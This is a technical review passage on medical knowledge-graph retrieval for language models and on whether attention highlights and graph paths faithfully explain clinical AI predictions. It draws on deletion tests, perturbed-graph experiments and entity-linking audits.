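A newer language model's training may already cover most of what a public medical graph contains. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested whether facts from PrimeKG improved four OpenAI models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One method added facts found near the question's terms in the graph. In the other, a language model wrote its own queries to the graph and retried those that failed. Neither changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% without the graph, and 91.3% and 92.0% with the two methods. Retrieved facts could be correct but add nothing, as when the search for a patient with diphtheria returned the standard antibiotics, which a model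 this strong could name without the graph.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then invented a set of drugs and diseases that no model could have seen. GPT-5.2 answered 21% of these questions correctly alone, about what guessing would give, and 100% with the graph. This gain was expected, since the graph contained every answer. In a related test, pasting the source text into the prompt also brought accuracy to 100%, so the models needed the missing facts but not necessarily a graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru develop the graph database used in these tests, which makes their negative result on the exam questions more convincing.

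Real facts from after a model's training fall in between. Without the graph, the models matched 13 drugs approved in 2026 to the right condition about 84% of the time, partly because drug names contain clues. The ending "-penem", for instance, marks a type of antibiotic. The exception was a rare blood cancer drug whose name gives no clue to its use. The models matched it correctly in 1 of 12 attempts on their own, and the graph supplied the answer.

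Retrieval can also make a strong model worse. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, studied passages of text instead of graph paths. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on medical exam questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. For another set of questions, medical experts judged only 22% of the retrieved passages relevant. With better searches and a filter for irrelevant passages, GPT-5.4 still scored one point lower on both tests than it did without retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B, which contains much less knowledge, gained from the same improvements. On 2,019 real dermatology consultations, its first choice was right 10.5 points more often than without retrieval.

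One of those improvements has the model reason about the case before it searches. For a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, the model first suspected parvovirus. The search then favoured evidence about parvovirus and found none for ehrlichiosis. A doctor shown those passages would have seen only support for the model's first guess. DR.KNOWS avoids this particular problem because it searches from the patient's findings rather than from a suspected disease.

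Graphs have helped more with rare diseases, where models know less. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, built a graph of genetic diseases that affect the face. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on open questions from 69% to at least 93% on cases that were already in the graph. In a fairer test, on cases from a separate database that were not in the graph, accuracy rose from 48% to 72% with a search by similarity. When the models had to write exact queries instead, GPT-4o reached only 60%, and Gemini-pro, which could rarely write a valid query, fell from 22% to 1%.

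A graph can also guide a conversation with a patient. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 14% of cases without a diagnostic graph and 22% with one. The average conversation also grew from 7.5 turns to 15.3, so some of the gain may have come from asking more questions.

The closest test to DR.KNOWS is in *LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by some of the same researchers. It introduces a faster graph search that can follow paths of up to five steps. A language model first proposes diagnoses, and the system deletes any that the graph does not connect to the patient's findings. In a second round, the model can add diagnoses from a list that the graph supplies.

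Adding paths of up to five steps lowered the scores of GPT-4.1's diagnoses for real patients but raised them for simulated ones. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored the quality of the diagnoses from 1 to 5. On the same intensive-care notes that Gao and colleagues had used, the average fell from 3.96 without the graph to 3.32 after the first round and 2.09 after the second. On the simulated patients of DDXPlus, it rose from 3.56 to 3.82. These figures are for UMLS, and PrimeKG gave a similar pattern.

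Long paths are probably part of the problem. In PrimeKG, a search from the findings in one of these notes reached an average of 215 possible diagnoses within two steps and 42,533 within five. Within five steps, the graph connects a patient to almost anything, so a path to a disease is very weak evidence that the patient has it.

The choice of graph matters too. When Cheng and colleagues used only the first round with GPT-5-mini, filtering with UMLS raised the F-score on the intensive-care notes from 23.6 to as much as 29.0. Filtering with PrimeKG lowered it from 19.4 to between 13.0 and 16.2, depending on the settings. Even the best UMLS filter raised precision (the share of suggestions that were correct) from 17% to 38% at the expense of recall (the share of the patient's diagnoses that the system found), which fell from 47% to 28%. A doctor would see a shorter list with a path supporting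 every diagnosis, but would not see the correct diagnoses that the filter had removed.

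## Whether attention weights show what the model used

Many diagnostic models, including DKEC and SHEPHERD, compute attention weights, and a developer can turn these into an explanation by highlighting the words or findings with the highest weights. A doctor who sees "fever" highlighted beside a diagnosis of pneumonia will naturally conclude that the model predicted pneumonia because of the fever. She may be wrong, because a word's weight only partly determines its effect.

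In a simple text classifier with attention, an encoder turns each word t of a note into a vector h(t). The model then computes

ŷ = σ( θ · Σ α(t) h(t) ),

where the attention weights α(t) add up to 1, θ is a list of learned numbers, and σ turns the total into a probability. Each word therefore adds α(t) × (θ · h(t)) to the total. The highlighting shows the weight α(t) but not the value θ · h(t).

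Suppose "fever" and "febrile" both have a value of 2, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2. Swapping the weights leaves the total at 2, but the display then highlights "febrile" instead of "fever".

That swap would not mislead anyone, because the two words mean the same thing. But most encoders mix information between words, so the vector for "the" can also carry information about the fever and have a value of 2. The model could then put most of its weight on "the" and still reach the same diagnosis. A heavily weighted word can also have a value of 0 and add nothing, or have a negative value and count against the diagnosis.

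### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their tasks included recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and telling acute from chronic anaemia. The main model used a recurrent encoder, which processes the words of a note in order and mixes information between them.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changed when they deleted the word, and the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word. On the hospital notes, the average agreement was between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to between 0.68 and 0.81. The low agreement is therefore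 probably due largely to the mixing of information between words.

Next, they shuffled each note's weights at random. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output almost the same. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

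Patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling the attention weights changed the model's predictions for them a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these patients' notes are almost enough to determine the diagnosis. Attention may therefore be most informative when the evidence is obvious, which is when a doctor least needs an explanation.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on five clinical tasks. Attention made the models more accurate. For example, it raised the AUC for predicting death within a year from 0.74 to 0.83. The AUC here is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random patient who survived. When the researchers replaced the learned weights with weights from a separate logistic regression, the AUC fell only to 0.80. For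 complications of knee surgery, the same replacement raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.81. A model can therefore highlight quite different words and still predict about as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Training fits the attention weights and the rest of the model together, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the link that was supposed to make them informative. Searching for alternative weights separately for each note also allows so much freedom that the search is bound to find some, and a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false.

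They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest gives every word the same attention weight. This hardly affected accuracy on two news tasks, so those tasks could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The effect was larger on the hospital notes, where the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

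The second test compared eight copies of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between copies, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less unusual. This variation is a drawback for doctors, though, because two equally accurate copies could highlight different words for the same patient.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a full second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while using different weights. Its training loss for each note was

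(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights).

The adversarial model and the original both had an F1 score of 0.775 for diabetes, and their predictions differed by 0.015 on average. Their attention weights differed by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's main result therefore holds despite the objection that nobody had trained a model to produce the altered weights, although the weights differed less than in their search.

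The last test passed the weights to a much simpler model that reads each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too.

| Source of the simple model's weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

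The original weights helped in both tasks. The adversary's weights were much worse for diabetes but just as good for anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the originals. So attention learns which words tend to indicate a disease. But this does not show that the original model relied on those words for a particular patient, which is how a doctor would interpret the highlighting.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They agree that their results should caution anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation. How easily the weights can change also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained adversaries successfully on the diabetes and anaemia notes, but the method failed on question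 answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Assigning a diagnosis to a note is much closer to the tasks where the method worked.

Attention weights can be just as uninformative in language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when a model is told not to use a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it did not. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal because it shows where information could flow but not whether the model uses it.

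### Deletion tests

A more direct check is to change the note and run the model again. Let x be the note, r the highlighted words, and P the model's probability for the diagnosis. Then

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone).

Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 from the full note, 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.85 from those words alone. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability from removing the highlighted words, is 0.60, and sufficiency, the drop from keeping only those words, is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and a sufficiency close to 0, because it depends on little else.

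These tests can also mislead. If a note contains both "fever" and "febrile" but the display highlights only "fever", deleting that word may leave the probability unchanged even though the model used it, because "febrile" supplies the same information. Deleting words also produces notes unlike any in the training data, which alone may change the prediction.

Deletion tests have led to better ways of ranking words. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. Combining each attention weight with its gradient identified the important words better than the weight alone. This should help because, in the simple classifier, the gradient of the total with respect to α(t) is θ · h(t), the value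 that ordinary highlighting leaves out.

### Highlights in medical coding

Hospitals assign each patient codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing and statistics. Models that assign these codes usually compute a separate set of attention weights for each code, as DKEC does for each diagnosis. Researchers have tested medical highlighting most thoroughly on coding, although coding is easier than diagnosis because the discharge summary often names the disease.

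Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested three such models, CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. They used discharge summaries from two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with either all the codes or only the 50 most common. They kept or removed the tokens (words or word fragments) with each model's highest attention weights. In their formulas, P is the model's accuracy across many notes rather than its probability for one patient, so the results show how faithful the highlights are overall but not which individual ones a doctor could rely on.

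PLM-ICD did well on sufficiency. With only its 200 top tokens, or 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% on the common codes and 25% on the full set. It did worse on comprehensiveness. Removing the top tokens hurt LAAT the most, while PLM-ICD lost less than even CAML on the MIMIC-III notes. Li and colleagues think PLM-ICD, whose encoder had already learned from a large amount of medical text, can find the same information elsewhere in the note. If so, its highlights show enough evidence for the code, but not all the evidence the model can use. A doctor who decided a highlighted sentence was wrong could not assume the prediction depended on it.

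Medical professionals marked the passages that supported each code in 150 discharge summaries. To measure plausibility, Li and colleagues compared these passages with the three models' top 200 tokens, terms found by entity linking, and passages chosen by language models. The table gives F1 scores for agreement on passages and on individual tokens.

| Source of the highlights | Same passages | Same tokens |
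|---|---|---|
| CAML | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| LAAT | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| PLM-ICD | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Entity linking | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6% | 30.1% |

The coding models' scores are very low, partly because the models highlighted 200 tokens per code. The annotators marked only about 13 per code on average, so a model that highlights 200 could score at most about 12% on tokens, even if it included every correct one. With 50 tokens the limit would be roughly 40%, but PLM-ICD scored only 8% to 10% in tests with 50 tokens on the common codes. The number of highlighted tokens therefore doesn't explain most of the mismatch with human annotators.

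The highlights can still be faithful when there is a mismatch, because if a model relies on odd words, a faithful explanation has to show them. The high scores of Gemini and Llama are no evidence of faithfulness. These models received the code and looked for text to support it, so they could have found support just as well for a code that another model had chosen for bad reasons.

Developers can also train a model's attention weights to match passages that people or language models have marked. When Li and colleagues did this with passages that Gemini had marked, PLM-ICD's token score rose from 9.5% to 10.6% and its coding accuracy hardly changed. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) examines coding models trained in a similar way on human annotations. It uses explanations from AttInGrad, which combines attention with gradients and had scored higher than the alternatives on faithfulness and plausibility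 in earlier tests.

Training attention to look right can make the weights more convincing without changing what the model relies on, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary learned different weights while making the same predictions. Developers who train attention this way should therefore repeat the deletion tests afterwards.

### Similar patients and simpler models

van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, tried to make highlights more faithful by giving the model less to do after the attention step. Their system, ProtoPatient, predicts a patient's discharge diagnoses from information available at admission. For each diagnosis c, attention weights combine the word vectors of the note into one vector v(c). The model also learns a typical vector, or prototype, u(c). The score is

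σ( −‖ v(c) − u(c) ‖ ),

so a patient scores higher the closer v(c) lies to the prototype. The doctor sees the highlighted words and the training patient closest to the prototype. That patient is the same for everyone with the same predicted diagnosis, so it shows what the model treats as typical of the disease, not who most resembles the current patient.

ProtoPatient was also more accurate than the standard models. Its average AUC across 1,266 diagnosis groups was 86.9%, compared with 83.5% for PubMedBERT, a medical language model with the same kind of encoder.

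Van Aken and colleagues tested faithfulness on sepsis, bleeding in the brain and pneumonia. They hid the top 10% of highlighted tokens, then the top 20%, and so on, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. It fell faster for ProtoPatient than for four after-the-fact explanation methods, but those methods were applied to a different model, PubMedBERT. ProtoPatient's highlights may be more faithful, or ProtoPatient may just lose accuracy more easily when words are missing. Applying the four methods to ProtoPatient would have separated these possibilities.

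Two doctors also reviewed 20 patients. They found the typical patient helpful for 17 of 23 main diagnoses and judged the highlights mostly relevant for 150 of 203 diagnoses overall. The results look less reassuring when split by whether the model was right.

| ProtoPatient's prediction | Diagnoses reviewed | Highlights mostly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 88 | 89% |
| Predicted but not recorded at discharge | 71 | 70% |
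| Missed | 44 | 50% |

When the model predicted a disease that the patient was not recorded as having, its highlights still looked relevant 70% of the time. Some of these patients probably had real risk factors, such as obesity for diabetes. Even so, a doctor could not catch most of these errors by checking whether the highlighted words made sense.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, trained a simpler model to imitate DR-CAML, a version of CAML, without changing DR-CAML itself. For each of 8,922 codes, they fitted a weighted sum of the words in the note to DR-CAML's predictions rather than to the true codes. A reader can see how much each word adds to the sum.

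The imitation was close to DR-CAML by some measures. Their outputs had a correlation of 0.79, and the imitation's average AUC for the true codes was 0.901, compared with 0.906 for DR-CAML. The lists of codes a user would see differed more. On average, 70% of DR-CAML's top eight codes for a patient were correct, compared with 48% of the imitation's.

Rudin objects to this kind of second model because it must be wrong about some patients. Wood-Doughty and colleagues respond that users can check whether the two models agree about a patient before relying on the explanation. That check would catch many failures, but two models can agree for different reasons. If most patients who take metformin have a note that mentions diabetes, one model could rely on the drug and the other on the word "diabetes".

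They also report more plausible explanations, with 65 of 99 rated informative, against 48 for DR-CAML. The ratings came from a program trained to imitate one clinician, whose judgement it matched only 67% of the time. Once they allowed for the program's uncertainty, the two models' ranges overlapped.

### Attention over graph edges

Attention weights on the edges of a graph network have the same weakness as those on words. In the extreme case of GRAPE, the graph had no effect on the diagnosis, so its attention weights could have taken any values without changing the result. A display of the graph's strongest edges would have looked like medical reasoning but would not have explained the diagnosis.

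Graph networks also have several rounds of message passing, each with its own weights. Researchers usually average an edge's weights over the rounds. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, show why this is wrong. Suppose the edge from fever to pneumonia has a weight of 0.9 in the first round and 0.25 in the second, and pneumonia keeps its own previous value with a weight of 0.25 in the second round. Only a quarter of what arrived in the first round then survives, so the edge's contribution is

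0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475,

while the average is 0.575.

The error can be much larger for distant edges. Suppose an edge from malaria to fever has a weight of 0.9 in both rounds. Its average is 0.9, so a display would rank it above the edge from fever to pneumonia. But information from malaria can reach pneumonia only by moving to fever in the first round and then to pneumonia in the second. Multiplying the weights of those two steps gives 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Information that reaches fever in the second round is too late to affect pneumonia.

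Shin and colleagues' method, GATT, multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes. It was more faithful than averaging on both real and synthetic graphs, and it requires no retraining. They conclude that graph attention networks are highly explainable when one reads the weights correctly. That conclusion seems too strong for diagnosis, because GATT uses only the weights, not the vectors that travel along the edges. An edge with a high score could carry a vector that makes no difference to the diagnosis.

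Some graph networks instead select the part of the graph that is meant to explain each prediction. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested four of these designs on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. The tests measured how much the prediction changed when the network received only the selected part, and how often the prediction's correctness changed when that part was removed. Both tests were repeated with a random part of the same size.

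A good score can mean very little without this comparison. One design, ProtGNN, had a perfect score on the first test for one set of molecules, but so did random selection. Random parts did at least as well as the explanation in 5 of 14 comparisons on the first test and 7 of 14 on the second. These counts exclude two cases where ProtGNN's predictions were too poor to assess.

One network's explanations failed even though it classified every artificial graph correctly. The correct answer depended on whether the graph contained a house shape or a ring of five nodes. Removing the part of the graph that the explanation highlighted changed only about 1% of the network's answers, while removing a random part changed half of them. The network must have been using something that its explanations left out.

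Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype-based designs may match a graph to a prototype faithfully but lose that faithfulness when they translate the match back into nodes and edges. ProtoPatient could have a similar problem, since its encoder mixes information between words before the attention step. These tests show that a design intended to be self-explaining needs the same testing as any other, but none of the graphs were clinical, so the tests do not measure how often a diagnostic system would fail.

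Developers do not always do this testing. *Structured Information Matters* (2025) adds a graph of each patient's problems, tests and treatments to PLM-ICD, which raised the average F1 score on the 50 most common codes from 64.6% to 67.8%. The paper also says that the new model gives better explanations, and its evidence is the words highlighted in two patients' notes. Both examples are for arterial catheterisation, the code on which the model had improved most, although the paper describes them as not cherry-picked. It reports no deletion test.

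In the first note, the model highlighted "hypotensive" and "blood pressure", which is plausible because doctors use an arterial catheter to monitor blood pressure continuously. In the second, it also highlighted "a right IJ was placed", which refers to a catheter in a neck vein. The paper treats this phrase as relevant because it describes another type of catheterisation, but the highlight could equally mean that the model confuses the two procedures. Deleting the phrase and running the model again would show whether the prediction depended on it.

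## What happens when the graph is wrong, incomplete or ignored

Researchers can run deletion tests on a graph as well as on a note, by removing or changing the graph's edges. Some models perform about as well with a damaged graph as with a correct one, so the graph paths that a system displays as reasons may not be what its predictions depend on.

### Four faults

Suppose the man with the itchy forearm has ringworm, and a false edge in the graph links ring-shaped borders to scabies. Scabies then moves up the list, just as the false edge to rash moved pneumonia down. The display shows the false edge as a reason for scabies, so a doctor who knows scabies well can dispute that link.

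A missing edge is harder to notice. If the graph doesn't link ringworm to ring-shaped borders, the classifier loses its best evidence for ringworm and may rank eczema above it. The display then shows why eczema ranked first, but not that the edge is missing.

Entity linking can attach the wrong facts to the patient. A program may miss the "no" in "no family history of psoriasis", much as DR.KNOWS did with the drug allergy, or take "worse in the cold" to mean the common cold. Every edge on the display can then be medically correct even though the path starts from something that is not true of this patient. Checking the edges against a textbook will not reveal the error, so the doctor has to go back to the note or the patient. The program also cannot link a finding the doctor never recorded, such as the ring-shaped border.

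Finally, the model can ignore the graph even when the edges and links are all correct, much as GRAPE did. The diagnosis is then no better than it would be without the graph, but the display can still show a convincing path from the ring-shaped border to ringworm.

### Accuracy with a meaningless graph

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) directly tests whether models use a graph's meaning, though in tasks outside medicine. Some of the models answered multiple-choice questions with help from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). Others recommended music or films using a graph of facts about the items. The researchers trained each model on the original graph, froze the model, altered every edge in the graph and tested the model again.

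They altered the edges in five ways. In the first four, they swapped the relations of random pairs of edges, replaced each relation with the least plausible one available, reconnected each edge to an entity that had not been a neighbour, or deleted all but ten edges. In the fifth, a program learned to replace relations so that the facts became implausible but the model's performance stayed high.

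The table gives the results for one question-answering model, MHGRN, and one recommender, RippleNet.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | OpenBookQA, accuracy | Last.FM (music), AUC | MovieLens (films), AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4% | 62.0% | 0.508 | 0.913 |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% | 0.562 | 0.975 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% | 0.562 | 0.975 |
| Least plausible relations | 52.2% | 67.6% | 0.562 | 0.975 |
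| Edges reconnected | 52.2% | 67.0% | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% | 0.460 | 0.902 |
| Learned replacements | 55.5% | 67.7% | 0.563 | 0.973 |

With the learned replacements, performance stayed almost the same on three of the four datasets, although the graph had largely lost its meaning. On OpenBookQA, for example, the average plausibility of an edge fell from 0.93 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the fourth dataset, CommonsenseQA, the learned replacements kept only about half of the graph's benefit, and the simpler alterations removed all of it. The edges may matter more there because the questions come from ConceptNet.

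The OpenBookQA results give the strongest reason to doubt graph explanations. MHGRN beat the model without a graph by six points, yet it kept nearly all of that lead when only ten of the graph's edges were left. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's contribution with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4%. Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than the facts in the graph, perhaps from how the larger model trained.

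The recommenders did use part of the graph. Changing the relations barely affected RippleNet, but reconnecting or deleting edges had a larger effect, so it relied on which items were connected rather than on what the connections meant. The results with learned replacements also apply only partly to ordinary errors, because the program chose those replacements to preserve performance. Raman and colleagues point out that insensitivity to altered edges could be useful when nobody can fully clean up a graph. But edges cannot explain a model's answers if turning them into nonsense leaves those answers unchanged.

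Three people also rated the paths to which MHGRN gave the most attention, for questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored only 0.08 to 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer. Paths from the altered graph scored about the same (0.10 to 0.12). The raters agreed with one another only slightly, so the exact figures are uncertain, but even the correct graph seldom gave people a usable reason.

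### Medical tests with altered graphs

In the closest medical repeat, *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) tested QA-GNN and GreaseLM, two systems that answer exam questions by combining a language model with a graph network. They retrained each system with four releases of UMLS, two subsets of it, and an empty graph with only two placeholder concepts. QA-GNN's accuracy was 37.5% to 38.7% with the six real graphs and 37.4% with the empty one, a difference within the variation between training runs. GreaseLM scored 37.7% to 39.3% with the real graphs and 36.7% with the empty one, so it may have gained a little from them.

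Zeng and colleagues retrained the models each time, so their result means that QA-GNN does not need UMLS to reach its accuracy. A version trained with UMLS might still use it. Both systems are also weak by current standards, and a graph that adds nothing to them could in principle help a better system.

*KAT-GNN* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) compared edges from SNOMED CT with the same number of random edges as a control. The model predicts coronary artery disease from the earlier records of 53,567 patients. When it used only diagnoses, its AUC was 0.756 with no added edges, 0.759 with random edges and 0.765 with SNOMED CT edges. The medical content therefore helped, but random edges supplied about a third of the small gain. The AUC was highest when the model added only the 3% of possible edges with the closest relationships in SNOMED CT. Adding 10% lowered it to 0.753, below the model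 with no added edges.

For laboratory results, SNOMED CT edges raised the AUC only from 0.923 to 0.924. Laboratory values predict the disease much better than past diagnoses do, so a graph has less to add. In DermKG, removing every edge also barely changed balanced accuracy.

Some tasks do depend on the graph. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces questions that require both a fact about the patient and a fact from PrimeKG, such as whether a drug is unsafe for someone whose laboratory results show organ damage. Its system, MM-KG, ranked the correct one of five candidates first 57.5% of the time. Deleting the relation that held the answer, or replacing or shuffling the retrieved facts, reduced this to between 18.5% and 29.9%, while guessing would give 20%. But PrimeKG brought no measurable improvement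 in predicting which patients would die.

MedRAG's loss of 19 points with randomly chosen facts fits this pattern, as does a result from drug research. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which predicts how drugs change gene activity, reports that shuffling the graph's edges cut performance from 0.708 to 0.537, below that of models with no graph. A graph seems to matter when the task requires a specific relation that the rest of the model cannot supply. In many diagnostic tasks, though, the patient's findings and the training data already contain most of the information.

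The kind of damage also matters when a system does use its graph. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) damaged 20% of UMLS in three ways. Performance fell after the researchers deleted nodes or inserted false edges, but they do not report a fall from deleting edges at random. Other routes through a dense graph probably make up for many missing edges, though not for a disease with only one or two links. In *GraphMed-LT* (2025), a system for medical conversations, changing the relations on 20% of edges did more harm than linking errors or irrelevant retrieved facts at the same rate. The opposite happened with RippleNet, so a developer cannot predict from one system how another will respond.

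### Findings that reach the wrong node

Linking programs make many errors even on short, clear text. Zeng and colleagues manually checked every link that two common programs produced for 40 exam answer options. They counted a link as generic if the concept was present but clinically uninformative.

| Program | Links | Correct | Generic | Wrong | Options with a correct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
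| MetaMap | 180 | 36% | 25% | 39% | 40 of 40 |
| scispaCy | 122 | 47% | 19% | 34% | 36 of 40 |

MetaMap missed nothing but made more wrong links than correct ones. scispaCy was more precise but left four options without any correct concept. The sample is only ten questions, and answer options give little context for choosing between senses of a word. A clinical note gives more context, but it also contains negations and abbreviations.

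A failed link can also go unreported. In the files that QA-GNN's developers released, the program had found no concept in 59% of answer options. When it found none, the code inserted a fixed placeholder, serine (an amino acid) for a question or ethanol for an answer, and the graph network processed facts about these substances that were unrelated to the case. Zeng and colleagues discovered this only by reading the code, since none of the papers they reviewed disclosed such a substitution. Accuracy was about the same with a random placeholder or no retrieved facts, so nobody would have noticed the problem from the results.

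Even perfect linking would not help with findings that were not recorded in a form the system can read. Du and colleagues examined 28,582 intensive-care stays. In 29.9% of them, laboratory results showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as unsafe for that problem. A system that reads only diagnosis codes would miss the warning because it would have no code to link to the organ problem in the graph.

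### How accurate the edges are

None of these studies measures what share of the edges in UMLS or SNOMED CT is false. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* that neither vocabulary consistently records which drugs treat a disease or which procedures it calls for.

The MedCo system uses a language model to fill gaps in the graph. It first finds pairs of diagnoses, drugs and procedures that occur together in hospital records more often than they would by chance. The language model then chooses a relation for each pair, such as "treats" or "risk factor for", from a fixed list.

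Two clinicians rated 50 of the resulting edges from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct), and the average was 4.84. Edges labelled "treats" all received a 5. Edges labelled "no significant relation" had the lowest average, 4.40.

This is encouraging, but 50 edges is a small sample. Even if all 50 had been correct and the sample had been random, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The sample was not random. It consisted of five edges from each of the ten most common relation types, which left out rarer ones such as "contraindicated for", where an error could be most dangerous. Some of the sampled types were also easy to get right. For example, "co-occurs with" is nearly certain to be correct for two codes that the system selected because they occur together. Both clinicians worked for the health system of the researchers' university. MedCo links diagnoses, drugs and procedures, so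 the audit did not test the edges from symptoms to diseases that a differential mostly depends on.

An audit of existing edges also cannot detect missing ones. In *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?*, Yao, Sannabhadti and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could fill in missing edges. They asked four models to list the drugs for 30 disease codes and compared the answers with a reference graph they had assembled from several databases. With the best prompt for this measure, the models named at least one reference drug for over 90% of the diseases. But no model recovered more than 8.4% of the reference drugs with any prompt, and the best model's answers changed between runs.

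The low recall somewhat exaggerates the problem. Two of the three prompts gave the model only a disease code and asked for drug codes, which tests memory for codes as well as medical knowledge. The models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old. A more lasting lesson is that agreement between language models is poor evidence that an edge is correct. When the third prompt named the disease and specified a format, the models agreed with one another much more, with an overlap of up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their overlap with the reference fell below 0.03.

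The accuracy of a system's final answers is also a weak indicator of its graph's quality. *GraphMERT* (2025) compared three graphs on diabetes questions from three medical benchmarks. On the benchmark with the largest difference, scores ranged from 81% to 88%, a gap of five questions out of 75.

A faulty graph can also mislead developers who use it to judge a model's reasoning. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts the steps in a language model's diagnosis and checks them against a medical graph. The tool marks a step from one concept to another as an error if no path in the graph connects them. If the graph lacks a true relation, the tool can flag correct reasoning as wrong, and a developer who trusts the flag might train the model to avoid that reasoning. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or outdated relations can affect the results and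 suggest expert checks for sensitive cases.

### Whose patients, and how old the facts are

MedCo's edges come from intensive-care records at one hospital in Boston. MedCo discards pairs that seldom occur together, so a disease rarely seen in that unit gets few or no edges. Rotmensch and colleagues' emergency department graph had a similar bias, which made multiple sclerosis appear more common than it is. An edge can also be true in general but less useful for some patients. Eczema causes redness, but redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a system that relies on that edge may underestimate the likelihood of eczema in dark-skinned patients.

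Developers add further bias when they choose which parts of a vocabulary to keep. UMLS has 3.49 million concepts from 190 sources. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) reports that QA-GNN's graph has about 10,000 nodes because its developers kept only a drug database and a disease database. When Zeng and colleagues applied the same restriction to UMLS, over 98% of the linked concepts disappeared, leaving about one per exam question. The concepts needed also vary by specialty. One of the AI researchers who tried VeriLLMed suggested adding anatomy and surgical procedures so that it could handle surgical cases.

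UMLS is released twice a year, but 21 of the 25 papers that Zeng and colleagues reviewed did not state which release they had used. scispaCy, the most common linking program in those papers, uses a release from 2020 by default. Changing only the release altered the linked concepts for at least 99.4% of exam questions. An update would therefore change the input for nearly every patient, and a hospital would have to test the system again before using it.

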